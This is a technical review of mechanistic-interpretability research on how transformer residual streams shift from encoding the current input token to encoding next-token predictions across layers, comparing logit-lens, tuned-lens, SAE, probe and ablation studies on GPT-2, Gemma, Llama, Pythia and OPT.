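Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how strong these two pressures might be. A layer can rotate the stream only by adding the difference between the new vector and the old one, so to turn a vector by 90 degrees without changing its length, the layer has to add a vector about 1.4 times as long. Weight decay penalises the squares of weights, so if one layer needs weights of size 1 to make a change, the penalty is 1. If ten layers each make a tenth of the change with weights of size 0.1, the total penalty is 10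 × 0.01 = 0.1.

But these are preferences, and real models do drift. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite Belrose and colleagues' findings that the covariance of the stream's vectors differs more between layers that are further apart, and that the logit lens fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. The unembedding's influence on write directions should therefore weaken with distance from the end, perhaps at different rates in different models. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist expected the vectors to flip gradually in the middle from looking like the input to looking like the output, but did not find this.

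The forward half explains why early features depend on tokens, but not why late features depend on them less. Late layers can read the input too, since h₀ stays in the sum unless something cancels it. In *Attention Residuals* (2026), each layer combines all earlier outputs using learned weights instead of a fixed sum. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) reports the learned weights for a related model with 10 billion parameters and 15 layers, which keeps the embedding available as a separate source. The model's attention blocks spread their weight widely over depth and continue to draw substantially on the embedding and early blocks. A standard transformer may behave differently, but lack of access to the input seems unlikely to explain why late features have low input scores.

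A better explanation is that a late feature that depends only on the current token would do little to reduce the loss. The current token alone supports only a bigram guess. If other blocks already raise "Obama" after "Barack" to 95 per cent, a late feature that reads "Barack" and promotes "Obama" gets only a twentieth of the training signal it would get at a probability near zero, because the signal is scaled by p − y. The larger remaining errors occur where the current token isn't enough, so a feature that corrects them has to read some of the context. There would also be few later blocks to use a late feature that only marked the current token.

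This explanation is less rigorous than the derivations above. All blocks train at the same time and receive the same direct signal, so the equations don't imply that early blocks learn the bigrams. A late feature could still activate on "free" and promote "market", and such features may account for some of the exceptions in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2.

### Skipping layers in Llama 3.1 70B

If late layers act mostly through the unembedding, skipping one should change the model's prediction but hardly change what the layers after it do. Csordás and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 70B with ten school-level maths problems. They ran each problem twice, the second time skipping one layer, and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed relative to its size. They recorded the largest change across positions and problems so that a rarely used connection between layers would still show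 up.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers' contributions considerably. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less, but affected the model's output about as much. Small writes alone can't explain the weak effect on later layers, because the unembedding reads the same stream as those layers do.

In a second version, the researchers skipped a layer only up to a certain position in the text and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on them, except for a few layers near the very top, so most of what the second-half layers write seems to serve the prediction at their own position. The logit lens's predictions also start to approach the model's final prediction at about the same depth.

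These results support the backward half, but the effect extends to earlier layers than the derivation requires. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, so even if we count each layer as a single block, a write by layer 41 has 2³⁹ paths to the logits, about 550 billion. The model appears to make little use of nearly all of them. The unembedding can explain why the very last layers have only direct effects, but something else must explain why the 39 layers after layer 41 mostly don't build on its output.

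Csordás and colleagues also replaced the vector at a single position with an average one, at different depths of Llama 3.1 8B. In an arithmetic problem, every token mattered for the answer until about the middle of the network, but mattered very little after that. The result was less clear for a question that required combining two facts. The arithmetic result doesn't fit easily with the attention blocks in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* that keep drawing on the embedding, though a large weight on a source doesn't prove that the output depends on it.

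### Changing what the last layer has to predict

If the output end shapes the late layers, changing the training target should change what those layers represent. Voita and colleagues trained three transformers with six layers and 512 dimensions on the same data, from the same starting parameters, but with different objectives. The first predicted the next token. The second was a masked model, which sees the whole sentence with some tokens hidden or replaced and has to recover the original token at each of those positions. The third was the encoder of a translation system, whose top layer feeds a decoder and has no unembedding.

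The researchers wanted to know how much information the stream at each layer holds about the input token. They collected vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted each layer's vectors into 10,000 clusters, and calculated the mutual information between cluster and token. Mutual information measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

In the next-token model, information about the input token fell steadily from layer to layer. It also fell in the translation encoder, but much less sharply. In the masked model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers.

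The recovery would be expected if the output end shapes the last layers. No tokens were hidden or replaced in this measurement, so the input token was also the correct output. To separate the two, Voita and colleagues ran the masked model again on positions where a random token replaced the original. At these positions, information about the input token fell with depth, while information about the correct output rose. The top layers of a masked model therefore represent their target, which in ordinary text is the input token. Neither result would be expected if deeper layers simply became more abstract regardless of the objective.

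The researchers obtained a similar curve without estimating mutual information. They took 1,000 occurrences each of 100 words, mixed in 9,000 occurrences of words with similar embeddings, and checked how often a vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. The amount that vectors changed from one layer to the next also became steadily smaller with depth in the translation encoder, but not in the other two models, which had to predict a token.

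Changing the objective affects the training signal for every layer, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the unembedding from that of the task. The models are also small by today's standards, and the experiment measures the stream as a whole, not individual features. Both methods compare vectors by distance. If later writes greatly outweigh the embedding, the token will appear lost even if a later block could still read it. "Losing information" here means that the token no longer has much effect on the vector's position.

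### Deleting features for single tokens

More recently, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied individual SAE features that are specific to one word and its variants. They first counted the features whose strongest activations come mostly from a single word. In GPT-2 small, 91 per cent of these were in layer 0, as expected from the forward half of the argument. But the residual stream there contains little besides the embedding, so this result was almost inevitable. In the Gemma models, such features are spread over layers 0 to 4, and Gemma 2 9B has hardly any in layer 0.

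For the deletion experiment, Cho and colleagues instead compared each feature's write direction with every row of the embedding matrix and kept features that clearly matched one token better than any other. Wherever such a feature was active, they subtracted its contribution from the residual stream, ran the rest of the model, and measured the change in the matching token's logit. They used 4,096 passages of 128 tokens each. For comparison, they also deleted other features of the same SAE that had similar average activations.

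In 178 of 208 tests, the token's logit fell significantly more than in the comparison group. Each test covered one layer of one model with one set of SAEs. The difference was significant at all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, but at only 9 of 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B with the GemmaScope SAEs, which was the weakest result.

The researchers measured indirect effects by applying the logit lens at later layers and recording how much the deletion changed the result. The table compares the first and last quarters of the layers. GemmaScope and BatchTopK are two kinds of SAE trained on the same models.

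| Model and SAEs | Logit change, first quarter | Logit change, last quarter | Later disruption, first quarter | Later disruption, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 | 64,000 | 4,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GemmaScope | −0.020 | −0.262 | 29,000 | 4,000 |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 | 7,000 | 1,000 |
| Gemma 3 1B, GemmaScope | −0.010 | −0.043 | 400 | 100 |

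Cho and colleagues conclude that early deletions disrupt the layers that follow, while late ones change the output directly. They describe the damage to the logit as 13 to 30 times greater in late layers. That is true of Gemma 2 2B, but in Gemma 3 1B the damage is only about three to four times greater.

The view that the two ends shape the features near them predicts the rise in logit damage. An early feature for "primary" marks the current token, and since the next token is rarely "primary" again, deleting the feature should do little to lower that token's logit. A late feature with a similar write direction promotes "primary" as the next token. However, the way the researchers chose features makes some late damage almost inevitable. Because Gemma's embeddings are tied, they were in effect choosing write directions close to a row of W_U, and removing such a direction just before the unembedding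 will usually lower the logit.

The growing norm of the stream may also contribute. When the norm is larger, features tend to add longer vectors, and removing a longer vector does more damage. The comparison features had similar activations within each layer, but this doesn't correct for differences between layers. If the norm in the Gemma models grew fivefold, as it does in GPT-2 XL, that could account for the ratios in Gemma 3 1B but not for those in Gemma 2 2B.

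The disruption figures are weaker evidence because they add up the effects on all later layers. In a model with 26 layers, the first six have an average of 22.5 layers after them and the last six have 2.5, a ratio of nine to one. Three of the four disruption ratios in the table are only about 4 to 7, so they could arise even if early deletions disturbed each later layer no more than late ones did. Only the ratio of 16, for Gemma 2 2B with BatchTopK, is too high to be explained by the number of later layers alone.

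The measured downstream effects also depend on the SAEs. With the two kinds used for Gemma, deletions at 92 to 100 per cent of layers had a detectable effect on at least one later layer. With the LlamaScope SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, deletions at 31 per cent of layers had such an effect. Most of these were among the first ten layers, which have more later layers where an effect could appear.

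## The view that the first layer already converts the input

In GPT-2, the shift from the current token to the next seems to happen almost at once. According to *interpreting GPT*, the input is no longer visible after a single layer, whereas nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change.

### The disappearing input in GPT-2

nostalgebraist ran the 48-layer GPT-2 on passages such as the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and applied the logit lens after each layer. Before the first layer, the lens returns the current token, because GPT-2 ties its embeddings. After the first layer, it almost never does. The top token is sometimes nonsense, such as "Garland", and sometimes a simple guess at what comes next. After "an aut", an early guess is "oreceptor", which later gives way to "oregressive". After "model with 175", an early guess is "million".

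To compare whole distributions, nostalgebraist computed the KL divergence between the final prediction and the logit-lens prediction at each layer. The divergence dropped sharply after the first layer and then shrank smoothly. This led nostalgebraist to suggest that, from the first layer on, GPT-2 mostly works on predictions. This would make some sense, since keeping the vector similar to the current token for many layers would leave fewer layers to turn it into the next token.

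### A smaller jump when measured from the input

A commenter pointed out that KL divergence isn't a distance. It depends on which distribution comes first, and it doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so a layer can be close to the output without being far from the input. nostalgebraist agreed and added new measurements to the post.

The original measurement also exaggerates the first jump. If p is the final distribution and q the one at some layer, the divergence is

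$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p_t \log\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

Before the first layer, q gives nearly all its probability to the current token and almost none to any plausible successor, so the fractions are huge. nostalgebraist's divergence values there were far above 30. If the first layer merely flattened q until all 50,257 tokens were equally likely, the divergence would fall to at most log 50,257, or about 10.8 with natural logarithms. Much of the drop could therefore come from moving probability away from the current token, without any progress towards predicting the right successor.

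The new measurements use the input's distribution as the first argument of the divergence. Since that distribution gives the current token x a probability close to 1, the divergence is roughly −log q(x), which measures how improbable the current token has become. It still jumped after the first layer, but far less than before, and it stayed below 30 throughout. The current token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, whereas a random rank would average about 25,000.

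The lens also showed some tokens much more clearly than others. One test prompt begins "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter" and later repeats "when people say". At the first "plasma", the word kept a very high rank in later layers. The model later predicts "plasma" after the repeated phrase, though only in its last few layers. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that the model can copy them later. But "G" and "PT" faded at their first appearance in the GPT-3 abstract, and three commas in the same passage had very different ranks, so how well the model preserves a token can't depend only on which token it is.

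Another possibility is that GPT-2 stores "plasma" as the kind of word that follows "plasma". The token would then no longer show up in the lens, but the model would still have the information. nostalgebraist doubted this for two reasons. Layers don't share weights, so each would have to learn separately how tokens map to their successors. The early guesses should also look like naive continuations, but they were just as often nonsense.

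The second doubt depends on the logit lens being able to decode early layers, which is uncertain even for GPT-2. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens doesn't show the input vanishing. Belrose and colleagues found that its top token is often the input token in more than half of these models' layers.

### Measuring the turn with linear maps

Another commenter on nostalgebraist's post suggested fitting a linear model to reconstruct the input from each layer. Chang and Bergen did this five years later, and fitted a second map to the output. They collected the stream at 128,000 token positions. If the rows of $X_\ell$ are the vectors after layer ℓ, the map back to the input is

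$$L_{\text{in}} = \arg\min_L\; \lVert X_\ell L - X_0\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert L\rVert^2$$

with α = 1. The map to the output, $L_{\text{out}}$, replaces $X_0$ with the vectors after the last layer. This is ridge regression, an ordinary linear fit with a penalty on large entries, which keeps the entries stable when dimensions of the stream are correlated.

To measure how much a map rotates its input, Chang and Bergen compute the map's d eigenvalues. These are complex numbers, and the non-real ones come in pairs, a ± bi. An eigenvalue's magnitude describes stretching, and its angle in the complex plane describes rotation. For example, a map that turns a plane by 53 degrees and doubles all lengths has the eigenvalues 1.2 ± 1.6i, with magnitude 2 and angle 53 degrees. Chang and Bergen ignore the magnitudes, since rescaling a feature doesn't change its direction, and report the median angle. For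 a large matrix of independent random numbers, the median would be about 90 degrees.

In GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers, the first layer raises the rotation to the input from 0 to 56.2 degrees and lowers the rotation to the output from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. After one layer, the stream is therefore closer to the output than to the input by this measure. The first layer accounts for 24 degrees of the turn towards the output, compared with about 2 degrees per layer if every layer contributed equally.

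This is good evidence that the first layer does something unusual, but that layer doesn't complete the conversion. About two thirds of the original rotation to the output remains for the other 35 layers.

The 56.2-degree angle also doesn't show how much information about the input is lost. A linear map could recover the current token perfectly after any rotation, and the angle doesn't measure how well the map fits. The starting value of 0 is guaranteed because the map from the embeddings to themselves is essentially the identity.

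Deleting layers gives separate evidence that the first one is special. Belrose and colleagues removed the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time, letting the residual stream pass through unchanged. Removing the first layer seriously damaged the predictions, while removing any other made them barely worse. This would be expected if the first layer converts the input into a prediction, but also if it writes features of the current token that many later layers depend on.

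### Subnetworks that predict only bigrams

To study the conversion in its simplest form, Chang and Bergen looked for a small part of a trained model that predicts the next token from the current one alone. They froze the model's weights, gave each weight a mask value between 0 and 1, and trained the mask M to minimise

$$\mathrm{CrossEntropy}\big(P_{\text{bigram}},\, \text{masked model}\big) + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert M\rVert_1}{|M|}$$

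The first term rewards predictions that match bigram statistics. The second penalises the share of weights that the mask keeps. During training, the mask values move to 0 or 1, and the weights with a 1 form the bigram subnetwork. The mask doesn't apply to the embedding, the unembedding or the normalisation weights.

Chang and Bergen judged the subnetworks by surprisal, the loss at a single position. In eight Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to about a billion parameters, the surprisals of the best subnetworks correlated with those of a bigram model at 0.96 to 0.99. The subnetworks' correlation stopped improving at about 10 million weights, whatever the size of the model. For the full models, the correlation was 0.58 to 0.74. Most of the further analysis used sparser subnetworks. The one for GPT-2 large has about 730,000 weights, 0.1% of the model's weights outside the embeddings, and reaches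 a correlation of 0.946.

The first MLP block holds more of these weights than any other block. The subnetworks also reproduce the first-layer turn. In the Pythia 160M subnetwork, the first layer raises the rotation to the input from 0 to 47.0 degrees and lowers the rotation to the output from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees. A random subnetwork with the same number of weights in each block has a much weaker effect.

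One reader of nostalgebraist's post attributed the first-layer jump to context, since the first attention block is where the model starts using earlier words. But a similar jump occurs in the bigram subnetworks, whose predictions hardly depend on context. Some of the resemblance is due to the method, because Chang and Bergen measure the angle against the subnetwork's own output, and most of the later blocks in a sparse subnetwork have few weights with which to change the first layer's output.

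A trained mask may also select a subnetwork that the model doesn't use. Chang and Bergen repeated the search with random weights to see how much the results depend on the trained ones. The table shows correlations with bigram surprisal when subnetwork size isn't penalized.

| Source of the predictions | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small (retrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork of the trained model | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
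| Subnetwork of random layers between trained embeddings | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Subnetwork of an entirely random model | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
| Trained embeddings joined by a fitted linear map | 0.615 | 0.936 | 0.921 |
| Trained embeddings alone | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |

When the embedding and unembedding are trained, a mask over random layers does almost as well as one over trained layers. Finding a bigram subnetwork is therefore little evidence of what the first layer has learned. The subnetwork's location is also little evidence, because its weights are concentrated in the first MLP block even in a random model. Chang and Bergen suggest this may be because early layers receive larger gradients.

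The last two rows support the view that the token tables matter, since the tables contain much of the information needed for bigrams. In two of the three models, a linear map can extract most of it. But multiplying W_E directly by W_U, as in the model without layers that Elhage and colleagues describe, predicts bigrams poorly, so something between the tables still has to convert the input.

Deleting the bigram subnetwork from the full model is a better test of whether the model depends on it. Chang and Bergen also trained masks to find subnetworks that preserve the full model's predictions with as few weights as possible. Deleting the bigram subnetwork raised the loss about as much as deleting one of these slightly larger subnetworks. Deleting a random subnetwork the size of the bigram one had almost no effect. Without its bigram subnetwork, GPT-2 large continued "This is a sentence that"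 with nothing but line breaks.

The two kinds of subnetwork also share many weights. In Pythia 1B, 38 per cent of the bigram subnetwork's weights are also in the subnetwork trained to preserve the full model's predictions, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance.

The models clearly need these weights, but they may not use them to make bigram predictions. Later layers could depend on whatever the first MLP block writes about the current token. Chang and Bergen don't claim that the full models make bigram predictions in their early layers. They consider the logit lens too weak to settle the question and the tuned lens too strong, since it can do the conversion itself.

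### Early guesses through a fitted lens

This problem affects studies that use the tuned lens to describe the first guess. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to four models predicting the next token of Wikipedia passages. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75 per cent of the top guesses were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with 33 per cent of the final predictions. Almost 80 per cent of these frequent early guesses changed by the last layer. With the logit lens, most early guesses were instead tokens outside the thousand most frequent.

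Gupta and colleagues conclude that models begin with statistical guesses and refine them as context accumulates. But the tuned lens would favour frequent tokens even if it could extract nothing useful from the residual stream. Training would then set its constant vector $b_\ell$ to produce the average prediction, in which the top token is always a very common one.

To check for bias in the lens, Gupta and colleagues trained another lens in which "the" counted a thousand times less towards the loss. "The" was still the second most common top guess in the early layers. This makes it less likely that the lens favours "the" only because the word was so common in its training data, but it doesn't show whether the model produced the guess or the lens computed it from the embedding.

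More recent models show an even larger gap between the two lenses. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* compares them on the 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2. From the first layer on, a fitted affine lens ranks the model's final choice first at about 20 per cent of positions. The logit lens finds almost none of these predictions until, on average, about the last fifth of the layers. Some information about the next token is therefore available very early, but not in the directions that W_U reads. These models work differently from GPT-2 if, as nostalgebraist proposed, GPT-2's stream is in the coordinates of the output from the first layer on.

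### Bigram guesses and token detectors

Even if the first layer writes a bigram guess, its features can still be input-tuned. If we ignore attention, a neuron in the first MLP block responds only to the current token, even if it writes in a direction that promotes likely next tokens, as the hypothetical "Barack" neuron does. The residual stream can therefore shift towards the output from the first layer on, while the features that shift it are still best described by their input.

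The next token is also far harder to predict after most tokens than after "Barack", so a list of promoted tokens would usually describe such a feature poorly. Features could therefore still shift from input-tuned to output-tuned with depth, even if the stream is converted early.

The features that Arad and colleagues found in early layers of Gemma 2 are harder to reconcile with an early conversion. The lists for "Delta" and "primary" consist of variants of those words rather than words that would follow them, which fits better with the late shift that Lys and colleagues report for Gemma.

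In other models, early neurons do promote successors. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, looking for neurons that detect one to five tokens. A neuron qualifies if these tokens account for at least 95 per cent of its activations and it activates at least 95 per cent of the time when one of them occurs. The largest model has 5,351 such neurons, most of which detect variants of a single word. One in layer 5 activates on "weather" and promotes "patterns" and "conditions", while one in layer 10 activates on "school" and promotes "girl", "boy" and "district".

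Different layers of the 66-billion-parameter model detect largely different tokens. No single layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000. Chang and Bergen contrast this with their own results, in which the residual stream shifts towards the next token much earlier. They describe the token-detecting neurons as occurring across all layers, but Voita and colleagues looked for them only in the first half of each network.

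Both findings may be right. Training a mask with a penalty on size identifies one small set of weights that is sufficient, and Chang and Bergen acknowledge that other weights may duplicate its function. Their largest model is also far smaller than the largest OPT model. The first layer could provide a rough guess for most tokens, which detectors in later layers then improve for particular words.

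The detectors could also help explain why the current token becomes less visible under the logit lens. More than 80 per cent of them suppress the tokens that activate them, so the "school" neuron makes "school" less likely as well as promoting "district". In OPT 125M, these effects are evidently too few or too weak to obscure the input token, since the logit lens still returns it in many layers. Where they do obscure it, the model can still retain the token's identity, because a vector that points away from "school" is still specific to "school" and a later block could use it to identify the current token.

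## The view that the input token persists until late layers

In Gemma 2 2B, unlike in GPT-2, the current token often remains the logit lens's top-ranked token for six layers or more, and the next token appears only in the last third of the network. Lys and colleagues attribute this to the residual connections, which carry the current token forward by default. They expect this to help when the next token depends mainly on the current one, and to interfere when it depends on something much earlier in the text.

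### Decoding Gemma 2 2B layer by layer

Lys and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer to a Wikipedia article about the Fourier transform. The table shows the lens's top tokens at four of the seven positions in the excerpt "musical chord into the intensities of its".

| Layers | At "musical" | At "chord" | At "intensities" | At "its" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | musical | chord | intensities, myself | its |
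| 7–9 | musical | chord | itself | its |
| 10 | musical | chords | itself | #### |
| 11–17 | musical | itself | itself | ####, WebVitals, feveral |
| 18–20 | musical | into | itself, of | constituent |
| 21–26 | instrument | into | of | constituent, component |

The researchers distinguish early layers that decode to the input token, middle layers that decode to nothing meaningful, and late layers that decode to the next token or something similar. How long the input token persists varies a lot between tokens. "Intensities" is gone by layer 7, while "musical" stays until layer 20.

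To measure this on more text, Lys and colleagues took 1,000 sequences from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At each layer, they counted how often the lens's top five tokens included the current token and how often they included the actual next token. The next token starts to appear more often than the current one at around layer 17 of 26.

Arad and colleagues found that output scores in the same model also begin to rise at about this depth. Some of this agreement is expected, because both groups use the logit lens and the SAE features correspond to directions in the same residual stream that Lys and colleagues decode.

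The current token may stop being visible before the crossover at layer 17. In the Fourier passage, six of the seven tokens have left the top of the list by layer 11, and most of the next tokens don't appear until layer 18 or later. If that passage is typical, the two curves cross where both are low. The next-token curve also has a ceiling, because it counts matches with the real text and the model is often wrong. After "musical", for example, the model finally predicts "instrument", but the article continues with "chord".

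### How far the embedding can fade and still show

A top-five count depends on a cut-off, so Lys and colleagues added two continuous measures. One is the cosine similarity between the stream and the embeddings of the current and next tokens. The other is the stream's position on the line between those two embeddings. With $e_{\text{in}}$ for the current token's embedding and $e_{\text{out}}$ for the next token's, this position is

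$$\pi_\ell = \frac{(h_\ell - e_{\text{in}})\cdot(e_{\text{out}} - e_{\text{in}})}{\lVert e_{\text{out}} - e_{\text{in}}\rVert^2}$$

which is 0 at the current token and 1 at the next. These measures also put the change in Gemma 2 2B at around layer 17. Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B show a similar course, with the change at different depths.

The second measure can rise even when the stream contains none of the output token's embedding. Suppose that the input and output tokens' embeddings are orthogonal and have length 1, and that the stream contains an amount a of the input embedding and b of the output embedding. Then $\pi_\ell = (1 + b - a)/2$. A stream that contains neither scores 0.5, so losing the input embedding is enough to move the score halfway along the scale.

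Cosine similarity has a different weakness. It falls as later writes dilute the embedding, even if nothing cancels it.

The logit lens is much less sensitive to dilution, because it only compares tokens with one another. Gemma 2 2B has a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. A random vector's cosine with a typical token's unembedding row is about 0.02 in absolute value, and the largest of 256,000 such cosines is about 0.1. The current token can therefore rank first as long as its cosine with the stream is above roughly 0.1, which means its direction accounts for about 1 per cent of the stream's squared norm.

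In the invented case from earlier, with an embedding of norm 2 and orthogonal writes of norm 1, the embedding still has 7 per cent of the squared norm after all 52 of Gemma's blocks, and its cosine with the stream is 0.27. Dilution by unrelated writes would never hide the current token from the lens in such a model. "Intensities" probably vanishes by layer 7 because blocks wrote something that matches other tokens' rows better, or partly cancelled the embedding. Real token rows are not random, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

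### The input token in BLOOM and OPT

The current token persists longer in BLOOM and OPT 125M, where the lens often returns it in more than half the layers. Belrose and colleagues illustrate this with only one text per model, so the evidence is less systematic than the Wikitext count. In the BLOOM 560M example, the lens gives the current token a very high probability at many layers and positions.

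Belrose and colleagues regard this as a defect of the logit lens, since they want to know what the model would predict, while Lys and colleagues treat the same kind of output as a measurement of the residual stream. Both readings can be right, because the stream may well point towards the current token and also contain a prediction in directions that the lens doesn't pick out.

In BLOOM 560M, the tuned lens gets much better next-token predictions from the layers than the logit lens does. This is some evidence that the layers contain information about the output that the logit lens misses, though in early layers the tuned lens may do part of the conversion from input to output itself. Even if it does, a decoder returning the input token doesn't show that the vector contains nothing about the output.

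### Information about the token without its direction

The claim that the input token persists until late layers can be about direction or information. As a claim about direction, it means the residual stream at a late layer still points more towards the token's row in W_E than towards other tokens' rows. The logit lens can test this when embeddings are tied. The claim about information is that some decoder fitted to that layer could recover the token.

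If the input token's embedding direction persists in the stream, so does information about the token's identity, because comparing the stream with the rows of W_E can recover the token. The information can also persist without that direction, since a rotation like the one nostalgebraist imagined would hide the token from the logit lens without losing any information.

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, provide evidence on whether information about the input token persists. They ran 38,000 prompts through several models and recorded the residual stream at each prompt's last position. They compared it with the stream at the same layer when the model sees only a start-of-text marker and a single token. For a prompt ending in "tea", the natural comparison is with "tea" on its own.

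The two vectors have a very high cosine similarity in every model and layer that Dooms and Wilhelm tested. This could be misleading, because if all vectors at a layer share a few very large coordinates, any two of them will have a high cosine similarity. Belrose and colleagues found that two outlier dimensions dominate the covariance of the residual stream in Pythia 12B from layer 4 on.

A second measurement avoids most of this problem. Dooms and Wilhelm checked which token, given to the model alone, produces the vector closest to the one from the prompt. At every layer, including the last, it was the prompt's own last token, or the same token with different capitals or spacing, in more than 20 per cent of cases. This was true even for Gemma 2B, where a random guess among 256,000 tokens would almost never be right. A trained decoder could probably do better than this simple comparison, so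 20 per cent is a low estimate of how often the token can be recovered.

However, the vector for "tea" alone includes everything the model has computed from "tea" up to that layer, including any prediction of the next token, so it differs from the embedding of "tea". Suppose a model's first layer turns each token into a bigram prediction and its other layers change little. At every later layer, the vector for "tea" in a sentence would be close to the vector for "tea" alone, but neither would have to point towards the embedding of "tea". Dooms and Wilhelm's finding is therefore compatible with an early conversion from input token to prediction.

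### Token features in the middle of GPT-2

Dooms and Wilhelm were interested in how the current token affects SAEs. An SAE has to reconstruct the whole residual stream, so if much of the stream depends on the current token, many features will reconstruct common tokens. In a public SAE for layer 8 of the 12-layer GPT-2 small, 76 per cent of the features activate on at least one token given without context. Dooms and Wilhelm labelled 13 of the first 21 features as responding to a single token or a group of tokens, such as "told" or the words for weeks, months and years.

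This is a surprising number of input-tuned features two thirds of the way through a network. Cho and colleagues placed 91 per cent of GPT-2 small's single-word features in layer 0, so the two counts must depend heavily on the SAE or on the criterion. The labels cover few features, but if they are roughly right, GPT-2 small has features that detect the current token at a depth where the logit lens would rarely return it. The read directions of these features would have to match whatever representation of the token earlier blocks have left.

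Dooms and Wilhelm then gave the SAE a separate vector for each token, so that its features no longer had to reconstruct the token:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

Here $W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$ is the vector for the current token t. Its value at the start of training is the residual stream that the model produces for t alone. In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the modified SAE uses about 25 per cent fewer active features than an ordinary SAE to reconstruct the stream equally well.

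The proportional gain from the lookup vectors shrinks with depth in Pythia 1.4B, which has 24 layers. At layer 12, replacing the stream with an ordinary SAE's reconstruction raises the model's loss by 7.6 per cent, while using an SAE with the lookup vectors raises it by 4.5 per cent. At layer 20, the figures are 15.5 and 12.1 per cent. The lookup removes about 40 per cent of the increase at layer 12 but only about 20 per cent at layer 20. This would be expected if the current token's share of the stream shrinks with depth but does not disappear. The SAEs in this comparison had little training, so the exact figures may not mean much.

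### Which tokens later layers lose

Trained classifiers, or probes, test more directly whether information about the input token persists. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) used them to recover a word regardless of its grammatical ending, so "walks" and "walked" count as the same word. In the middle layers, probes on the residual stream average about 0.6 to 0.9 accuracy, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for probes on the outputs of attention heads. The word becomes harder to recover in later layers, but its grammatical form remains easy to recover throughout.

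The input token becomes harder to recover much sooner at some positions. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to recover the current token and its neighbours from each layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the last token of multi-token words and of names such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in early layers, for both the current token and the preceding ones. The researchers found no such drop at other positions.

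Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Once a model has recognised the word, the fragment "astern" does little to help predict what follows. Feucht and colleagues suggest that early layers replace such fragments with a representation of the whole word or name. A vector for "northeastern" would still imply that the last token was "astern", but a linear probe trained on all kinds of tokens may not recover that token.

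This could explain some of the variation that Lys and colleagues saw between tokens, but not all of it. "Musical" and "intensities" are both single tokens in Gemma, yet they leave the top of the list 14 layers apart. This may be because many words can follow "musical", so the model has little to replace it with until the late layers. Lys and colleagues don't test this explanation.

### Where the two views conflict

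The input token can remain the stream's closest match even after the stream has turned far from the input, so it could persist until late layers despite the rotations that Chang and Bergen measured. If every vector turned by 56 degrees in the first layer, its cosine with the embedding would still be 0.56, far above the 0.1 or so that the logit lens needs in the rough calculation above. The two groups studied different models, so we can't compare their measurements within a single model.

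The logit-lens results conflict if each is taken to describe transformers in general. In the 48-layer GPT-2, the current token is almost never the top prediction after the first layer. In Gemma 2 2B, it is often the top prediction for 6 to 10 of the 26 layers, and in OPT 125M, for more than half of the 12 layers. The method is the same, so the disagreement reflects differences between the models. Depth and size alone don't seem to determine the result, since OPT 125M has as many layers as GPT-2 small and about as many parameters.

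The findings about information do not conflict in this way. Dooms and Wilhelm could often identify the current token in the late layers of models including GPT-2 small. So GPT-2 seems to lose the token's embedding direction early but keep much of the information about the token. In the small next-token model that Voita and colleagues trained, information about the current token fell with depth as information about the next token rose, which fits neither extreme.

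### Weakening the residual path

If a persisting input token interferes with prediction, weakening the residual connection should help. Lys and colleagues tested this on GPT-2-style models with 12 layers and 150 million parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They multiplied the stream by a factor α at one layer:

$$h_{\ell+1} = \alpha\,h_\ell + F_\ell\big(\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\big)$$

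where $F_\ell$ is what the layer adds. Setting α to zero made training worse, because gradients then have to pass through the layer itself, so the researchers kept it above zero.

They first attenuated the stream at each of the 12 layers in turn. Attenuating it at the first layer helped most, and the last layer came second, although the late shift they found in Gemma might suggest that a late layer would work best.

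They also trained a gate to choose the layer. It began with equal weight on all 12 layers and could spread its weight over several, but after training almost all the weight was on the last layer. The resulting model did better than one with a fixed attenuation at that layer, which the researchers attributed to smoother training.

| Benchmark | Baseline score | Change with fixed attenuation | Change with learned gate |
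|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | 28.46 | +0.16 | +0.29 |
| LAMBADA | 32.99 | +0.39 | +0.53 |
| OpenWebText | 34.74 | +0.10 | +0.76 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 38.87 | +0.11 | +0.32 |

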